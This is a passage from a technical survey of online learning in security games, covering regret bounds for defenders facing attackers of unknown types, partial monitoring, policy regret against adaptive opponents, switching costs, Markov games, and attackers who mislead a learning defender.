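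Balcan and colleagues get around this by using the fact that the losses jump only at the switching points. Between 2/7 and 5/7 the first type always goes to A and the second always to B, and outside that range both types go to the same target. Within each of the three regions the defender's average loss is a straight line in $c$, so it is lowest at one end. The best $c$ for any sequence of attackers is therefore 0, 1, or a point right next to 2/7 or 5/7. With more targets, the regions in which every type's best response stays constant are many-sided solids, and the candidates are their corners. (Attackers may break ties against the defender, so she sometimes has to step slightly inside a region, which barely increases her loss.) There are finitely many candidates, so the defender can run an ordinary learning rule over them.

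A probability distribution over mixed strategies differs from a single mixed strategy because the attacker sees which mixed strategy the defender has drawn for the round. If the defender tosses a coin between $c=0$ and $c=1$, the attacker always knows which target has no guard and she loses 1, whereas she loses only 0.5 if she plays $c=1/2$. The model therefore assumes that attackers keep up with a mixed strategy that may change every round. This is implausible for a burglar who has to watch a building for weeks, and Balcan and colleagues suggest a learning rule that keeps the same mixed strategy for about $\sqrt T$ rounds at a time.

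There can be a great many corners. For 10 targets and 3 types their bound on the number is around $10^{34}$. With full information this hardly harms the guarantee, because regret depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. For $n$ targets and $k$ types the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T\,n^2k\log nk}\,.$$

Under partial information the defender sees which target the attacker hit but not his type. Running EXP3 over the corners would be far too slow, because its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of corners. Balcan and colleagues instead estimate how common each type is, because these frequencies determine the loss of every corner. Suppose there are three types and two targets, A and B. Under one defender strategy only the first type attacks A, and under another the first and second types both do. If A draws 50% of attacks under the first strategy and 70% under the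 second, the second type makes up about 20% of attackers. In general the defender needs at most $k$ such test strategies. For each one she only has to notice whether an attacker hit one particular target, which suits wildlife patrols that cannot watch a whole park.

The algorithm divides time into blocks, spends $k$ randomly chosen rounds of each block on tests, and updates its weights at the end of the block. With $Z$ blocks, the tests cost about $Z$ and learning from only $Z$ updates costs about $T/\sqrt Z$, ignoring everything but the number of rounds. These balance at $Z = T^{2/3}$, and the full bound is of order

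$$T^{2/3}\,nk\log^{1/3} nk .$$

For 10 targets, 3 types and a million rounds, with constants dropped, the regret bounds are about 0.03 per round under full information and 0.45 under partial information, on payoffs between −1 and 1. The partial-information bound is so poor because the algorithm, tuned as the paper prescribes, works in blocks of six or seven rounds and uses three rounds of each for tests. Lowering that bound to 0.03 would take nearly three billion rounds.

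### When any type of attacker may come

Both bounds require the defender to know every possible attacker type in advance. Balcan and colleagues prove that without some restriction on the types, no algorithm can guarantee low regret, even if the defender learns each attacker's exact preferences after the attack.

The proof uses a defender with one guard and three targets. She loses 1 from an attack on the first or third target and nothing from an attack on the second. She covers the first with probability $p$ and the third otherwise. Each attacker chooses the second target only if $p$ lies in a certain interval. The first attacker's interval is half of the range from 0 to 1, and each later attacker's interval is half of the previous one, with a coin toss deciding which half. The defender guesses right half the time at best, so she loses about $T/2$ in all. Yet in hindsight, some fixed $p$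 lies inside all the intervals and would have lost her nothing.

After 20 rounds the interval is about a millionth wide, so the attackers in this sequence need extremely fine-tuned preferences. A defender could reasonably doubt that she will ever meet such attackers, but if she rules them out, her guarantee depends on that assumption, and she still has to list the attacker types she might face.

### From $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$

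Chen and colleagues compare their result for bandit feedback with five earlier ones, the first of which is from the 2015 paper. *Optimal rates and efficient algorithms for online Bayesian persuasion* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) studies a related problem in which the leader commits to a way of releasing information. *Regret minimization in Stackelberg games with side information* (Harris, Wu and Balcan, 2024) and *Nearly-optimal bandit learning in Stackelberg games with side information* (Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025) let the players see some information about each round before they act. Personnat and colleagues (2025) allow several attackers at once but draw their types at random. The table gives the rates as Chen and colleagues report them. Its last column shows what the rate in $T$ amounts to per round after a million rounds, leaving out the numbers of targets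 and types.

| Paper | Attackers per round | Who picks the types | Regret grows as | Per round at $T=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcan and colleagues, 2015 | One | Adversary | $T^{2/3}$ | 0.010 |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, 2023 | Several | Adversary | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ | 0.004 |
| Harris and colleagues, 2024 (side information) | One | Adversary | $T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$ | 0.024 |
| Personnat and colleagues, 2025 | Several | Chance | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ | 0.004 |
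| Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025 (side information) | One | Adversary | $\sqrt T\log T$ | 0.014 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Several, each hitting one or more targets | Adversary, before play starts | $\sqrt T$ | 0.001 |

The logarithms are worth removing because a regret of $\sqrt T\log T$ is larger than one of $T^{2/3}$ until about 24 million rounds. The papers solve different problems, so the table does not rank them. For instance, fixed patrols that cover several targets together fit the 2015 paper's model but not Chen and colleagues'.

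Chen and colleagues' improvement comes from learning in every round instead of in special test rounds. With the two attacker types above and ties broken in the defender's favor, the corners are $c = 0$, 2/7, 5/7 and 1. Against the first type, $c=2/7$ loses 5/7 and $c=5/7$ loses 2/7. Against the second type, these losses are swapped. The corners $c=0$ and $c=1$, which always guard a single target, lose 1 against either type, which is the sum of the other two corners' losses. The defender therefore needs to estimate only the losses of $c=2/7$ and $c=5/7$, and can add them to get the loss at the other two corners. Chen and colleagues call these two strategies basis strategies. They choose them so that the loss of every corner is a weighted sum of the basis losses with coefficients between −1 and 1, which limits how much errors in the estimates can grow.

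Playing any corner then gives a clue about the basis losses. Write $\mathbf c(w)$ for the coefficients of corner $w$, $p(w)$ for its probability and $\ell(w)$ for the loss observed after playing it. The estimate of the basis losses is

$$\hat{\mathbf g} = S^{-1}\,\mathbf c(w)\,\ell(w),\qquad S=\sum_{w}p(w)\,\mathbf c(w)\,\mathbf c(w)^{\top}.$$

If the defender played only the basis strategies, this would amount to dividing by the probability of the strategy played, as EXP3 does. Suppose instead that the attacker is of the first type and the defender plays $c=2/7$ and $c=5/7$ with probability 0.4 each and $c=1$ with probability 0.2.

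| Strategy played | Probability | Loss observed | Estimate for 2/7 | Estimate for 5/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c=2/7$ | 0.4 | 0.714 | 1.339 | −0.446 |
| $c=5/7$ | 0.4 | 0.286 | −0.179 | 0.536 |
| $c=1$ | 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average | | | 0.714 | 0.286 |

Each estimate is far off, and some are negative, but on average they are exactly right. The defender never has to work out who attacked, which matters when several attackers strike at once and she sees only how many hit each target.

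The number of basis strategies is at most the number of types times the largest number of targets that one attacker can hit. For 10 targets, 3 types and one attack per round, the regret bound over a million rounds is 0.07 per round with constants included, or 0.04 with a more careful choice of exploration. Partial information raises regret far less than the 2015 figure of 0.45 suggested. Chen and colleagues also prove that regret must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$ in their model, even under full information. In their proof, coin tosses decide which of two strategies does better in each round, and after $T$ tosses one is usually ahead by something like $\sqrt T$.

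Computation is still a serious obstacle. The bandit algorithm keeps a weight for every corner, and the same example may have as many as $6\times10^{13}$ corners. Under full information, Chen and colleagues avoid listing the corners. Their defender keeps a tally of past attackers, adds random numbers to it and solves one mixed-integer program to find the best response to the randomized tally. Without the random numbers, she would be as exploitable as any other deterministic learner.

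### Records that miss some attacks

So far we have assumed that the defender observes her own results correctly, but real rangers miss some snares. If the defender knows how often they do so, she can correct for it just as EXP3 corrects for actions not taken. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the action has probability 0.2 and a loss of 0.6, the loss is recorded only half the time. Her estimate is then 6.0 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise. The mean is still 0.6, but the variance rises from 1.44 to 3.24, so she needs about twice as many rounds for the same accuracy. This correction works only if the misses are random. If a poacher hides his snares better on the days that matter, he corrupts the data in a way that dividing by an average detection rate won't fix.

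An unknown detection rate can be much worse for a defender than a low but known one. Suppose that a patrol protects every animal in its zone that day, whether or not the rangers find the snares. After 100 patrols in each of two zones, they have found 10 snares in zone A and 8 in zone B. If they find half of all snares in both zones, there were 20 in A and 16 in B, so the defender should patrol A. If they find half in A but only a quarter in B, where the undergrowth is thicker, there were 20 in A and 32 in B, so she should patrol B. Both cases would produce the same records, and another thousand patrols would only give more precise estimates of how many snares the rangers find per patrol in each zone. Whatever the defender does, she loses a fixed amount per patrol on average in at least one of the two cases. An unknown rate does no such harm if it is the same everywhere, because it doesn't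 change the ranking of the zones. Otherwise, the defender needs evidence from outside the records. For instance, she might plant dummy snares and count how many the rangers bring back.

The theory of partial monitoring addresses which feedback is good enough in general. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, describe a game by two tables, both known to the learner. For each pair of a learner's action and an opponent's choice, one table gives the loss and the other gives the signal the learner sees. The learner does not see the loss unless the signal reveals it. They show that the best achievable worst-case regret can grow in only four ways.

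A customs post can illustrate all four. An officer can wave a lorry through, turn it back or search it. Waving a smuggler through incurs a loss of 1, as does turning an honest driver back. Only a search reveals whether the driver was a smuggler. The outcome depends on the loss assigned to a search.

| Cost of a search | Class | Regret grows as | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trivial | 0 | She can search every lorry |
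| 0.3 | Easy | $\sqrt T$ | Searching is the best action when 30% to 70% of drivers are smugglers, so she can learn while doing well |
| 0.6 | Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | Searching is never the best action, so all information costs extra |
| No searches possible | Hopeless | $T$ | She never finds out who was a smuggler |

Whether a game is easy or hard depends on its pairs of neighbouring actions. Two actions are neighbours if a shift in the mix of outcomes can change the best choice directly from one to the other. A game is locally observable, and so easy, if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours by taking those two actions, or others that are just as good when the two are tied. It is only globally observable, and so hard, if she sometimes needs worse actions to estimate the difference. When searching has a loss of 0.6, waving through and turning back are neighbours,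 and neither gives her any signal. If no actions give her enough information, the game is hopeless. The simplest case, which *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) mentions, is two actions that always produce the same feedback.

Bartók and colleagues proved this for most finite games against an oblivious adversary. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) extended the classification to the rest, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removed a leftover logarithmic factor for easy games. A security game with known types and accurate reports is easy, but the 2015 algorithm's test rounds added regret as if the game were hard. The rangers' game is hopeless, because two states of the world look the same under every patrol but require different patrols. A defender should probably find out which class her game is in before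 she compares algorithms, since better feedback can help her more than a better learning rule.

### One fixed attacker, or a file of old attacks

Regret bounds require very few assumptions about which attacker comes next, but the defender needs more rounds to learn. If she faces the same attacker every time, she can learn much faster by using each round as a query, in which she commits to a randomized strategy and sees which target he attacks. *Learning optimal commitment to overcome insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) takes this approach. According to Balcan and colleagues, its algorithm finds an almost optimal strategy for a security game with a polynomial number of queries, where an earlier method could need exponentially many.

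With two targets, the defender can use binary search. An attacker who values A at 10 and B at 4 switches from A to B when the defender covers A with probability $c = 5/7$, or about 0.714. He attacks A when she tries 0.5 and B when she tries 0.75, so the switch point lies in between. After trying 0.625, 0.6875 and 0.71875, she knows it to within about 0.03, and after ten queries to within 0.001. But if an attacker of the other type answers the first query, he attacks B, and the defender then searches below 0.5 and never finds the switch point, whereas a learner with a regret guarantee would have recovered.

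Often the defender cannot run experiments at all and has only a file of past attacks. Sinha, Kar and Tambe, in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, ask how large the file must be. They use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, in which the learned model must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, predict almost as well as the best model in a chosen class, up to an error $\alpha$. The model gives the probability that the attacker hits each target, given the coverage of all of them, so he need not be perfectly rational. In one class, the probability of an attack on target $i$ with coverage $x_i$ is proportional to $e^{w x_i + c_i}$, where $w$ measures how strongly coverage puts attackers off and $c_i$ how attractive the target is otherwise. The other class allows any response that does not change too abruptly. The number of attacks needed for $n$ targets is of order

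$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+n\log\frac n\alpha\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+\frac{n^{n+1}}{\alpha^n}\Big)$$

respectively. For 10 targets, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, with constants dropped, that is about 5,000 attacks for the formula and $10^{23}$ for the flexible class. Such bounds can be very pessimistic. On records of 655 attacks in a Ugandan national park, the flexible model predicted better than the formula, as Sinha and colleagues report.

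Other researchers had noticed that models which predicted attacks well sometimes led to poor patrols, and Sinha and colleagues explain why. Suppose every record comes from nights with $c=0.5$, when the attacker with values 10 and 4 always chose A. The model "he always attacks A" fits perfectly. A defender who believes this model will guard A every night and expect to lose nothing, but the attacker will then take 4 at B. Their guarantee for the defender's payoff therefore requires the file to contain plenty of strategies close to the best one and plenty close to the one she ends up choosing. She doesn't know the best one in advance, so in practice the file has to cover a wide variety of patrols, and a hundred attacks spread over many schedules may be more useful to her than a thousand against one.

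### Attackers who respond only to the current round

In all these results on security games, each attacker responds only to the defender's current probabilities of protecting each target. Balcan and colleagues' full-information bound allows an adversary to choose the next attacker's type after seeing everything the defender has done, but that attacker still hits the target that is best for him in that round. For bandit feedback, their bound and that of Chen and colleagues both require the whole sequence of attackers to be fixed before play begins. One reason is that the test rounds in the 2015 algorithm are a fair sample of a block only if the order of attackers cannot depend on which rounds are tests.

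These guarantees therefore fit a stream of separate offenders, such as fare-dodgers or opportunistic thieves, better than a single organised gang. They do not cover attackers who plan over many rounds and might pass up a good target to mislead the defender, and they do not count any loss from switching patrols every night. Like external regret, the regret they bound has the weakness of holding the sequence of attackers fixed, even if steadier patrols would have driven some of them away.

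## Theory: opponents that react to the learner

External regret can mislead badly when the opponent reacts to the learner, as a repeated prisoner's dilemma shows. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

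A learner that always defects gets 5 once and then 1 per round. Its external regret is zero, because defecting was the best reply to every move the opponent made. But if the learner had always cooperated, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 3 per round. Policy regret measures this difference.

| Strategy over 1,000 rounds | Total earned | External regret | Policy regret |
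|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1,004 | 0 | 1,996 |
| Always cooperate | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

No strategy does well on both measures in this game. Whatever the opponent plays, cooperating earns 1 or 2 less than defecting, so a learner with low external regret must defect in almost every round. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) note in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that two players who minimise external regret in this game end up defecting against each other. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, but their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

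Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can even lower its external regret by raising the losses of the alternatives. If some action provokes the opponent into giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round, a learner that always plays that action has almost no regret but incurs a loss of 1 in every round after the first.

With $X_t$ for the learner's action in round $t$ and $f_t$ for the loss, as in the first section, the policy regret after $T$ rounds is

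$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big]\;-\;\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

External regret would have $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$ in the second sum. Against an oblivious adversary, the two are the same.

### An opponent who never forgets

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. In Arora and colleagues' proof, the adversary picks an action $y$ that the learner plays in the first round with probability $p > 0$. Every action has a loss of 0 in that round. If the learner played $y$, every action has a loss of 1 in all later rounds, and otherwise every action has a loss of 0. The learner's expected loss over $T$ rounds is therefore $p(T-1)$, while always playing another action would have lost nothing. With ten actions, the learner must play at least one with probability 0.1 or more in the first round, so the adversary can force a policy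 regret of about 0.1 per round however long the game lasts. The external regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round.

The learner makes its only mistake before it has seen anything, and nothing it does later can undo it. Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary aimed at EXP3, the bandit algorithm of the previous section. This adversary repeats EXP3's calculations using the learner's past moves, then sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose that action next. EXP3 drifts towards choosing all actions equally often, and with ten actions it loses 0.1 per round. If a learner always chose the same action, its average loss would shrink towards zero, because each loss would lower the probability that the adversary's copy of EXP3 gives that action, and that probability sets the action's next loss.

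### Holding each action for a batch

The proof fails if the adversary remembers only the last $m$ rounds. The learner can then find out what loss a fixed action would incur by repeating it until the adversary has forgotten everything else. Arora and colleagues turn this into a general method by dividing the game into batches of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$. An ordinary bandit algorithm picks one action per batch, the learner plays it throughout, and the algorithm then receives the batch's average loss as if it were the loss of a single round.

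If the algorithm plays the prisoner's dilemma in batches of 18 rounds, a batch of cooperation after a batch of defection scores 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other 17, an average of 2.83. A batch of defection after a batch of cooperation scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, an average of 1.22. The algorithm can then learn that cooperation scores higher, which it could never learn from single rounds.

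The policy regret has two main parts. The bandit algorithm makes only $T/\tau$ choices, but each counts for $\tau$ rounds, so if its own regret after $J$ choices is at most $R(J)$, this part is $\tau R(T/\tau)$. In the first $m$ rounds of each batch, the opponent may still be reacting to the previous batch, which costs at most $m$ per batch. With a possible incomplete batch at the end, the total is at most

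$$\tau R\!\left(\frac T\tau\right)+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau .$$

For EXP3 with $K$ actions, Arora and colleagues use $R(J)=\sqrt{7JK\ln K}$, which makes the first term $\sqrt{7K\ln K\cdot T\tau}$. Longer batches raise this term and lower the second. With $\tau=(7K\ln K)^{-1/3}T^{1/3}$, the bound becomes

$$(m+1)(7K\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

plus smaller terms. With ten actions, a memory of one round and a million rounds, the batches are about 18 rounds long and the main term is about 0.11 per round, half from each part. EXP3's bound on external regret in the same case is 0.013.

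The bound gets worse as the opponent's memory grows. If the opponent remembers ten rounds, the same batches give a bound of 0.60. If the memory length is known, the learner can use batches of about 85 rounds, which lowers the bound to about 0.23.

Batching can work badly for a guard, though. Take the two doors of the first section, with goods worth 3 behind the front and 1 behind the back, and a thief who tries whichever door was unguarded the night before. A guard who stays at one door for 18 nights loses the goods behind the other every night except perhaps the first. The best fixed choice is the front door, which loses 1 per night, so a batched learner that settles there has almost no policy regret. But a guard who tossed a weighted coin every night, choosing the front with probability 3/4, would lose only 0.75 per night on average against any thief, so low policy regret against fixed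 actions doesn't guarantee even the minimax value.

The guard can fix this by choosing among a few mixed strategies, such as "front with probability 3/4", and holding each choice for a batch. He could do even better by changing doors every night, which catches this particular thief each time. Regret against fixed actions doesn't account for that option, but Liu and colleagues' 2026 measure would, since it compares the learner with strategies that respond to the history of play.

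### The cost of switching

Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method could beat $T^{2/3}$. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that under bandit feedback no method can, except by logarithmic factors. Their opponent chooses all its losses in advance and adds 1 to the learner's loss whenever the learner changes its action. It therefore has a memory of only one round and reacts to the learner only mildly. For a defender, the added loss might be the cost of moving a checkpoint.

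In the proof, the losses of all actions follow the same random path, except that one action's loss is always slightly lower. A learner that stays with one action can't tell whether it has the better one, because it gets information about the difference only when it switches. Suppose the difference is $T^{-1/3}$, which is 0.01 over a million rounds. Ignoring constants, the learner needs about $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ switches to find the better action, and these add 10,000 to its total loss. If it instead stays with a worse action, it loses an extra 0.01 per round, which also adds up to 10,000.

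An ordinary random walk would carry the losses far outside the range from 0 to 1. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) allowed this in an earlier version of the result, in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*. Dekel and colleagues instead built a walk in which each round's loss is the sum of only a few random steps, at most 20 in a game of a million rounds. For example, the value in round 180 is the value in round 176 plus one random step, and the value in round 176 is the value in round 160 plus another. This keeps the losses in range, and a single switch still reveals little.

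The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate but differ greatly in size. For two actions, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret of $T^{2/3}/40$, or 0.00025 per round over a million rounds. So a defender with a fixed number of rounds may do much better than the upper bound suggests. Dekel and colleagues show that an adversary can force any bandit algorithm with the usual $\sqrt T$ guarantee, such as EXP3, to switch actions in a roughly constant share of rounds. If each switch adds a large loss, the algorithm's low external regret is of little use.

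Full information helps the learner against only some of these opponents. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues compare how policy regret grows under the two kinds of feedback. The table includes the later result by Dekel and colleagues and omits logarithmic factors.

| Opponent | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Oblivious, with switching costs | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
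| Memory of one round | Between $\sqrt T$ and $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Memory of two or more rounds | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Unlimited memory | $T$ | $T$ |

With switching costs and full information, the learner can compare actions without trying them, and existing algorithms need only about $\sqrt T$ switches. An opponent that remembers the previous two rounds can remove this advantage by delaying each loss by one round. The loss in the current round then depends on the learner's previous two actions and is the same for every current action, so seeing all the losses tells the learner only how its own past choice did. Even with full information, a guard doesn't learn what the thief would have done tonight if the guard had stood elsewhere on an earlier night.

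The wandering losses matter too, because Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if each round's losses are instead drawn independently from one fixed distribution, a learner with bandit feedback and switching costs can bring its regret back down to almost $\sqrt T$. The learner plays each remaining action for a long stretch, drops the bad ones and repeats. Over a million rounds, it needs only a handful of these stages.

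### Games with several steps

A patrol is a sequence of decisions, and the result of each affects what the guard can do next. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study policy regret in this setting. Each round is now an episode of $H$ steps in a Markov game with $S$ states, where the learner has $A$ actions at each step and the opponent has $B$. Before the episode, the learner chooses a policy, which specifies an action for every state and step. The opponent responds with his own policy, which can depend on the learner's last $m$ policies, including the current one. An opponent with $m=1$ therefore responds only to the current policy, like a Stackelberg follower.

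Their main results concern a learner with deterministic policies.

| Opponent | Policy regret, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | At least $T$ |
| Memory $m\ge0$ | At least $\sqrt{T(SA)^H}$ |
| Memory $m\ge1$, stationary | At least $\min\{T,\,A^{HS}\}$ |
| Memory 1, stationary, consistent | At most $H^3S^2AB+\sqrt{H^5SA^2BT}$ |
| Memory $m\ge1$, stationary, consistent | At most $(m-1)H^2SAB+\sqrt{H^3SAB}\,\big(SAB(H+\sqrt S)+H^2\big)\sqrt{T/d^*}$ |

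The first row is the old impossibility result again, with an opponent who remembers the learner's policy in the first episode.

Limiting the opponent's memory is no longer enough, as the second row shows. Even an oblivious opponent with a small set of policies can pick any of them in each episode, and the learner may then need exponentially many episodes in $H$. To rule this out, Nguyen-Tang and Arora require the opponent to be stationary, meaning that he always responds to the same recent policies in the same way.

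In an example of the third row, a guard makes five left-or-right decisions a night in a building with four rooms, which gives him $2^{20}$, or about a million, deterministic policies. A stationary burglar may still respond to each policy in a completely different way, so the guard learns nothing about one policy by trying another, even if the two differ in only one room. He may have to try them all, and his regret can grow linearly for roughly the first million nights.

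The fourth row also assumes that the opponent is consistent, meaning that if two of the learner's policies agree in a given state and step, the opponent behaves the same way there against both. The guard then has to learn only how the burglar responds to each action in each room at each step, which is 40 responses instead of a million. The learning algorithm estimates these responses from past episodes and plays whichever policy would do best if the burglar and the building were as favourable as the data allow. If the burglar also has two actions and the guard can earn up to 1 per step, the bound after a million nights is about 0.32 per night out of a possible 5, with constants and logarithms dropped.

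When the opponent has a longer memory, as in the last row, the learner again has to hold each policy for a while. It plays each test policy for $m-1$ episodes without recording anything, so that the opponent forgets the previous one, and then collects data. In the bound, $d^*$ is the smallest positive probability with which any policy leads to any combination of state, step and action. If it is 0.1 in the guard's building, the bound doesn't fall below the maximum of 5 per night until about 15 million nights have passed. The $\sqrt T$ rate is better than the $T^{2/3}$ of the bandit results because a stationary opponent cannot make the losses follow a random walk. The algorithms also have to search through all the policies, which is infeasible in a larger building.

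### Would a real attacker be consistent?

Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for a self-interested opponent. They say that an opponent who responds arbitrarily is hard to learn about but gains nothing by doing so, and that one who has worked out the learner's strategy and plays optimally would have to be consistent.

That last step seems wrong for attackers who plan ahead. Suppose a burglar decides whether to climb a fence based on whether the guard will be at the safe an hour later. Two guard policies may be the same at the fence but differ at the safe. A burglar who best-responds will climb against one policy and walk away from the other, while a consistent burglar has to do the same thing at the fence against both. This problem disappears in games with a single step. In games with several steps, consistency better describes an opportunist who reacts to what he finds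 at each point.

Small departures from consistency do limited harm. If the probabilities of the opponent's actions may differ by a factor of about $1+\zeta$ where exact consistency would make them equal, the bound rises by a term of order $\zeta T$. With $\zeta=0.05$, this adds roughly 0.05 per episode, and the addition does not shrink as the number of episodes grows. The burglar at the fence departs from consistency by much more than this, and an attacker may also do so on purpose to mislead the learner.

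Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, replaces consistency with a smoothness condition and allows for players who see only part of the state. Under the smoothness condition, a slight change in the learner's behaviour, as the opponent would predict it from his observations, can change his response only slightly. If the learner's observations also reveal enough about the state, policy regret again grows as $\sqrt T$, with a matching lower bound. The learner keeps one policy for an epoch, allows later epochs to be longer, and ends an epoch early if the data do not fit the model on which the policy is based. The opponent may have unlimited memory, provided that the influence of older policies decays geometrically.

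Smoothness suits attackers who choose better targets more often but make mistakes. It excludes the standard attacker in a security game, who switches from target A to target B as soon as coverage of A passes 5/7. It also excludes the burglar at the fence, because the condition compares only the guard's expected actions at the current step. So the theory with the best rates doesn't cover an attacker who plans several steps ahead and best-responds exactly, which is probably the one a defender would most like to cover.

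### When the opponent is learning too

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that the worst cases may arise only because theorists allow opponents who don't care about their own results. They prove that external and policy regret can conflict, as they do against tit-for-tat, but argue that a self-interested opponent would more likely use a learning algorithm too. If both players use stable no-regret algorithms, both also have low policy regret.

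Here, an algorithm is stable if replacing the opponent's last $m$ moves would barely change the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Randomized Weighted Majority and EXP3 are both stable. The total change over $T$ rounds is at most about $m\sqrt T$, which averages 0.001 per round for $m=1$ and a million rounds. The proof uses the idea that if the opponent hardly reacts to the learner's recent moves, holding the opponent's moves fixed in the benchmark makes little difference.

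The result is convincing in the prisoner's dilemma because an opponent using a no-regret algorithm will end up defecting whatever the learner does. A learner that defects therefore has no regret.

It is less convincing in the two-by-two commitment game of the first section. There the row player always does better with a than with b, so two no-regret learners end up at a and c, and she gets 1. If she played b in every round, the other learner would gradually switch to d, and she would get 2. Her policy regret by the original definition is therefore about 1 per round. But the 2018 theorem uses a modified definition that replaces only her last $m$ moves. A slow learner hardly reacts to so few moves, so b is still evaluated against c, where it earns nothing, and she has no policy regret by this definition. The two definitions agree for opponents whose moves depend only on the last $m$ rounds,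 but a no-regret learner's moves also depend on earlier rounds.

Liu and colleagues make the related criticism that an opponent who is insensitive to recent history has little power to adapt. Tit-for-tat, for example, depends entirely on the other player's last move. The 2018 result therefore covers only the short-term reactions of opponents who adapt slowly.

### What counts as a short memory

Liu and colleagues also question whether bounded memory is a natural assumption in repeated games. For example, an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma might look only at the last round and defect if either player defected in it. If the learner defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, then keeps defecting for the rest of the game in response to his own defections. The definition by Arora and colleagues considers only the learner's moves, so it treats this opponent's memory as unlimited,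 because his move can depend on a defection the learner made any number of rounds ago.

This gives a more natural version of the impossibility result. Until the learner defects, it can't tell this opponent from one who always cooperates. If it never defects, it misses 2 per round against the opponent who always cooperates. If it tries defecting early, it may lose about 2 per round from then on.

Liu and colleagues prove that low regret against strategies that respond to history requires limits on the memory of both the opponent and the comparison strategy. The comparison strategy also must not change too quickly. Their main condition requires the influence of old events to fade exponentially. If two histories share their last $L$ rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma=1/2$ and ten shared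 rounds, the probabilities may differ by at most about 0.05%. The punishing opponent violates this condition, but an opponent who forgives with some probability in every round can satisfy it.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) limits how strongly the opponent reacts to the past, not how much of it the opponent remembers. The opponent's total sensitivity to the past over $T$ rounds must stay within a limit of order $\sqrt T$, which is about 1,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. This assumption is neither weaker nor stronger than bounded memory, because an opponent within the limit may remember everything, while a fixed penalty for switching can exceed the limit even though it requires a memory of only one round.

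A defender can't check any of these limits before she meets the attacker. If she doesn't want to assume any of them, she can choose a benchmark that doesn't depend on how he would have reacted. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) uses the value of the game at equilibrium and gives a regret bound that holds against adaptive opponents. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses the best payoff that a single action can guarantee. With that benchmark, regret against any opponent grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if the zero-sum game has a strict equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The game with the guard and two doors has no such equilibrium, and security games with more targets than guards often don't either.

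Such benchmarks may also be very easy to meet when the players' interests are not directly opposed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best payoff a player can guarantee is 1, so a learner that always defects against tit-for-tat meets the benchmark and never learns that it could have received 3.

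## Theory: opponents that manipulate what the learner learns

A defender who learns from attacks gives the attacker a reason to sometimes attack targets he values less. If he passes up a valuable target while she is collecting data, she may conclude that he doesn't want it and leave it exposed later.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. A defender has one guard, who can cover either target A or target B, and she loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker values A at 3 and B at 1, and gets nothing if he meets the guard. A defender who knew these values would cover A three quarters of the time. The attacker would then expect 0.75 from either target. Ties are usually assumed to break in the defender's favor, so he would attack A, and she would lose 0.25 on average.

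Suppose instead that she has to learn how much he values each target by trying different schedules and watching where he attacks. In every trial, he attacks as if A were also worth only 1 to him. She concludes that he values the targets equally and splits the guard's time evenly. He then attacks A for an expected payoff of 1.5 instead of 0.75, and her average loss doubles to 0.5. She can't detect the deception from her records, because an attacker who really did value the targets equally could have behaved the same way.

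Lying lowers the attacker's payoff during the trials. When the defender covers A with probability 0.6, he expects 1.2 at A and only 0.6 at B, but he has to attack B to keep up the pretence. Gan and colleagues leave out this loss because they expect the learned schedule to run for much longer than the trials, so their attacker is in effect fully patient.

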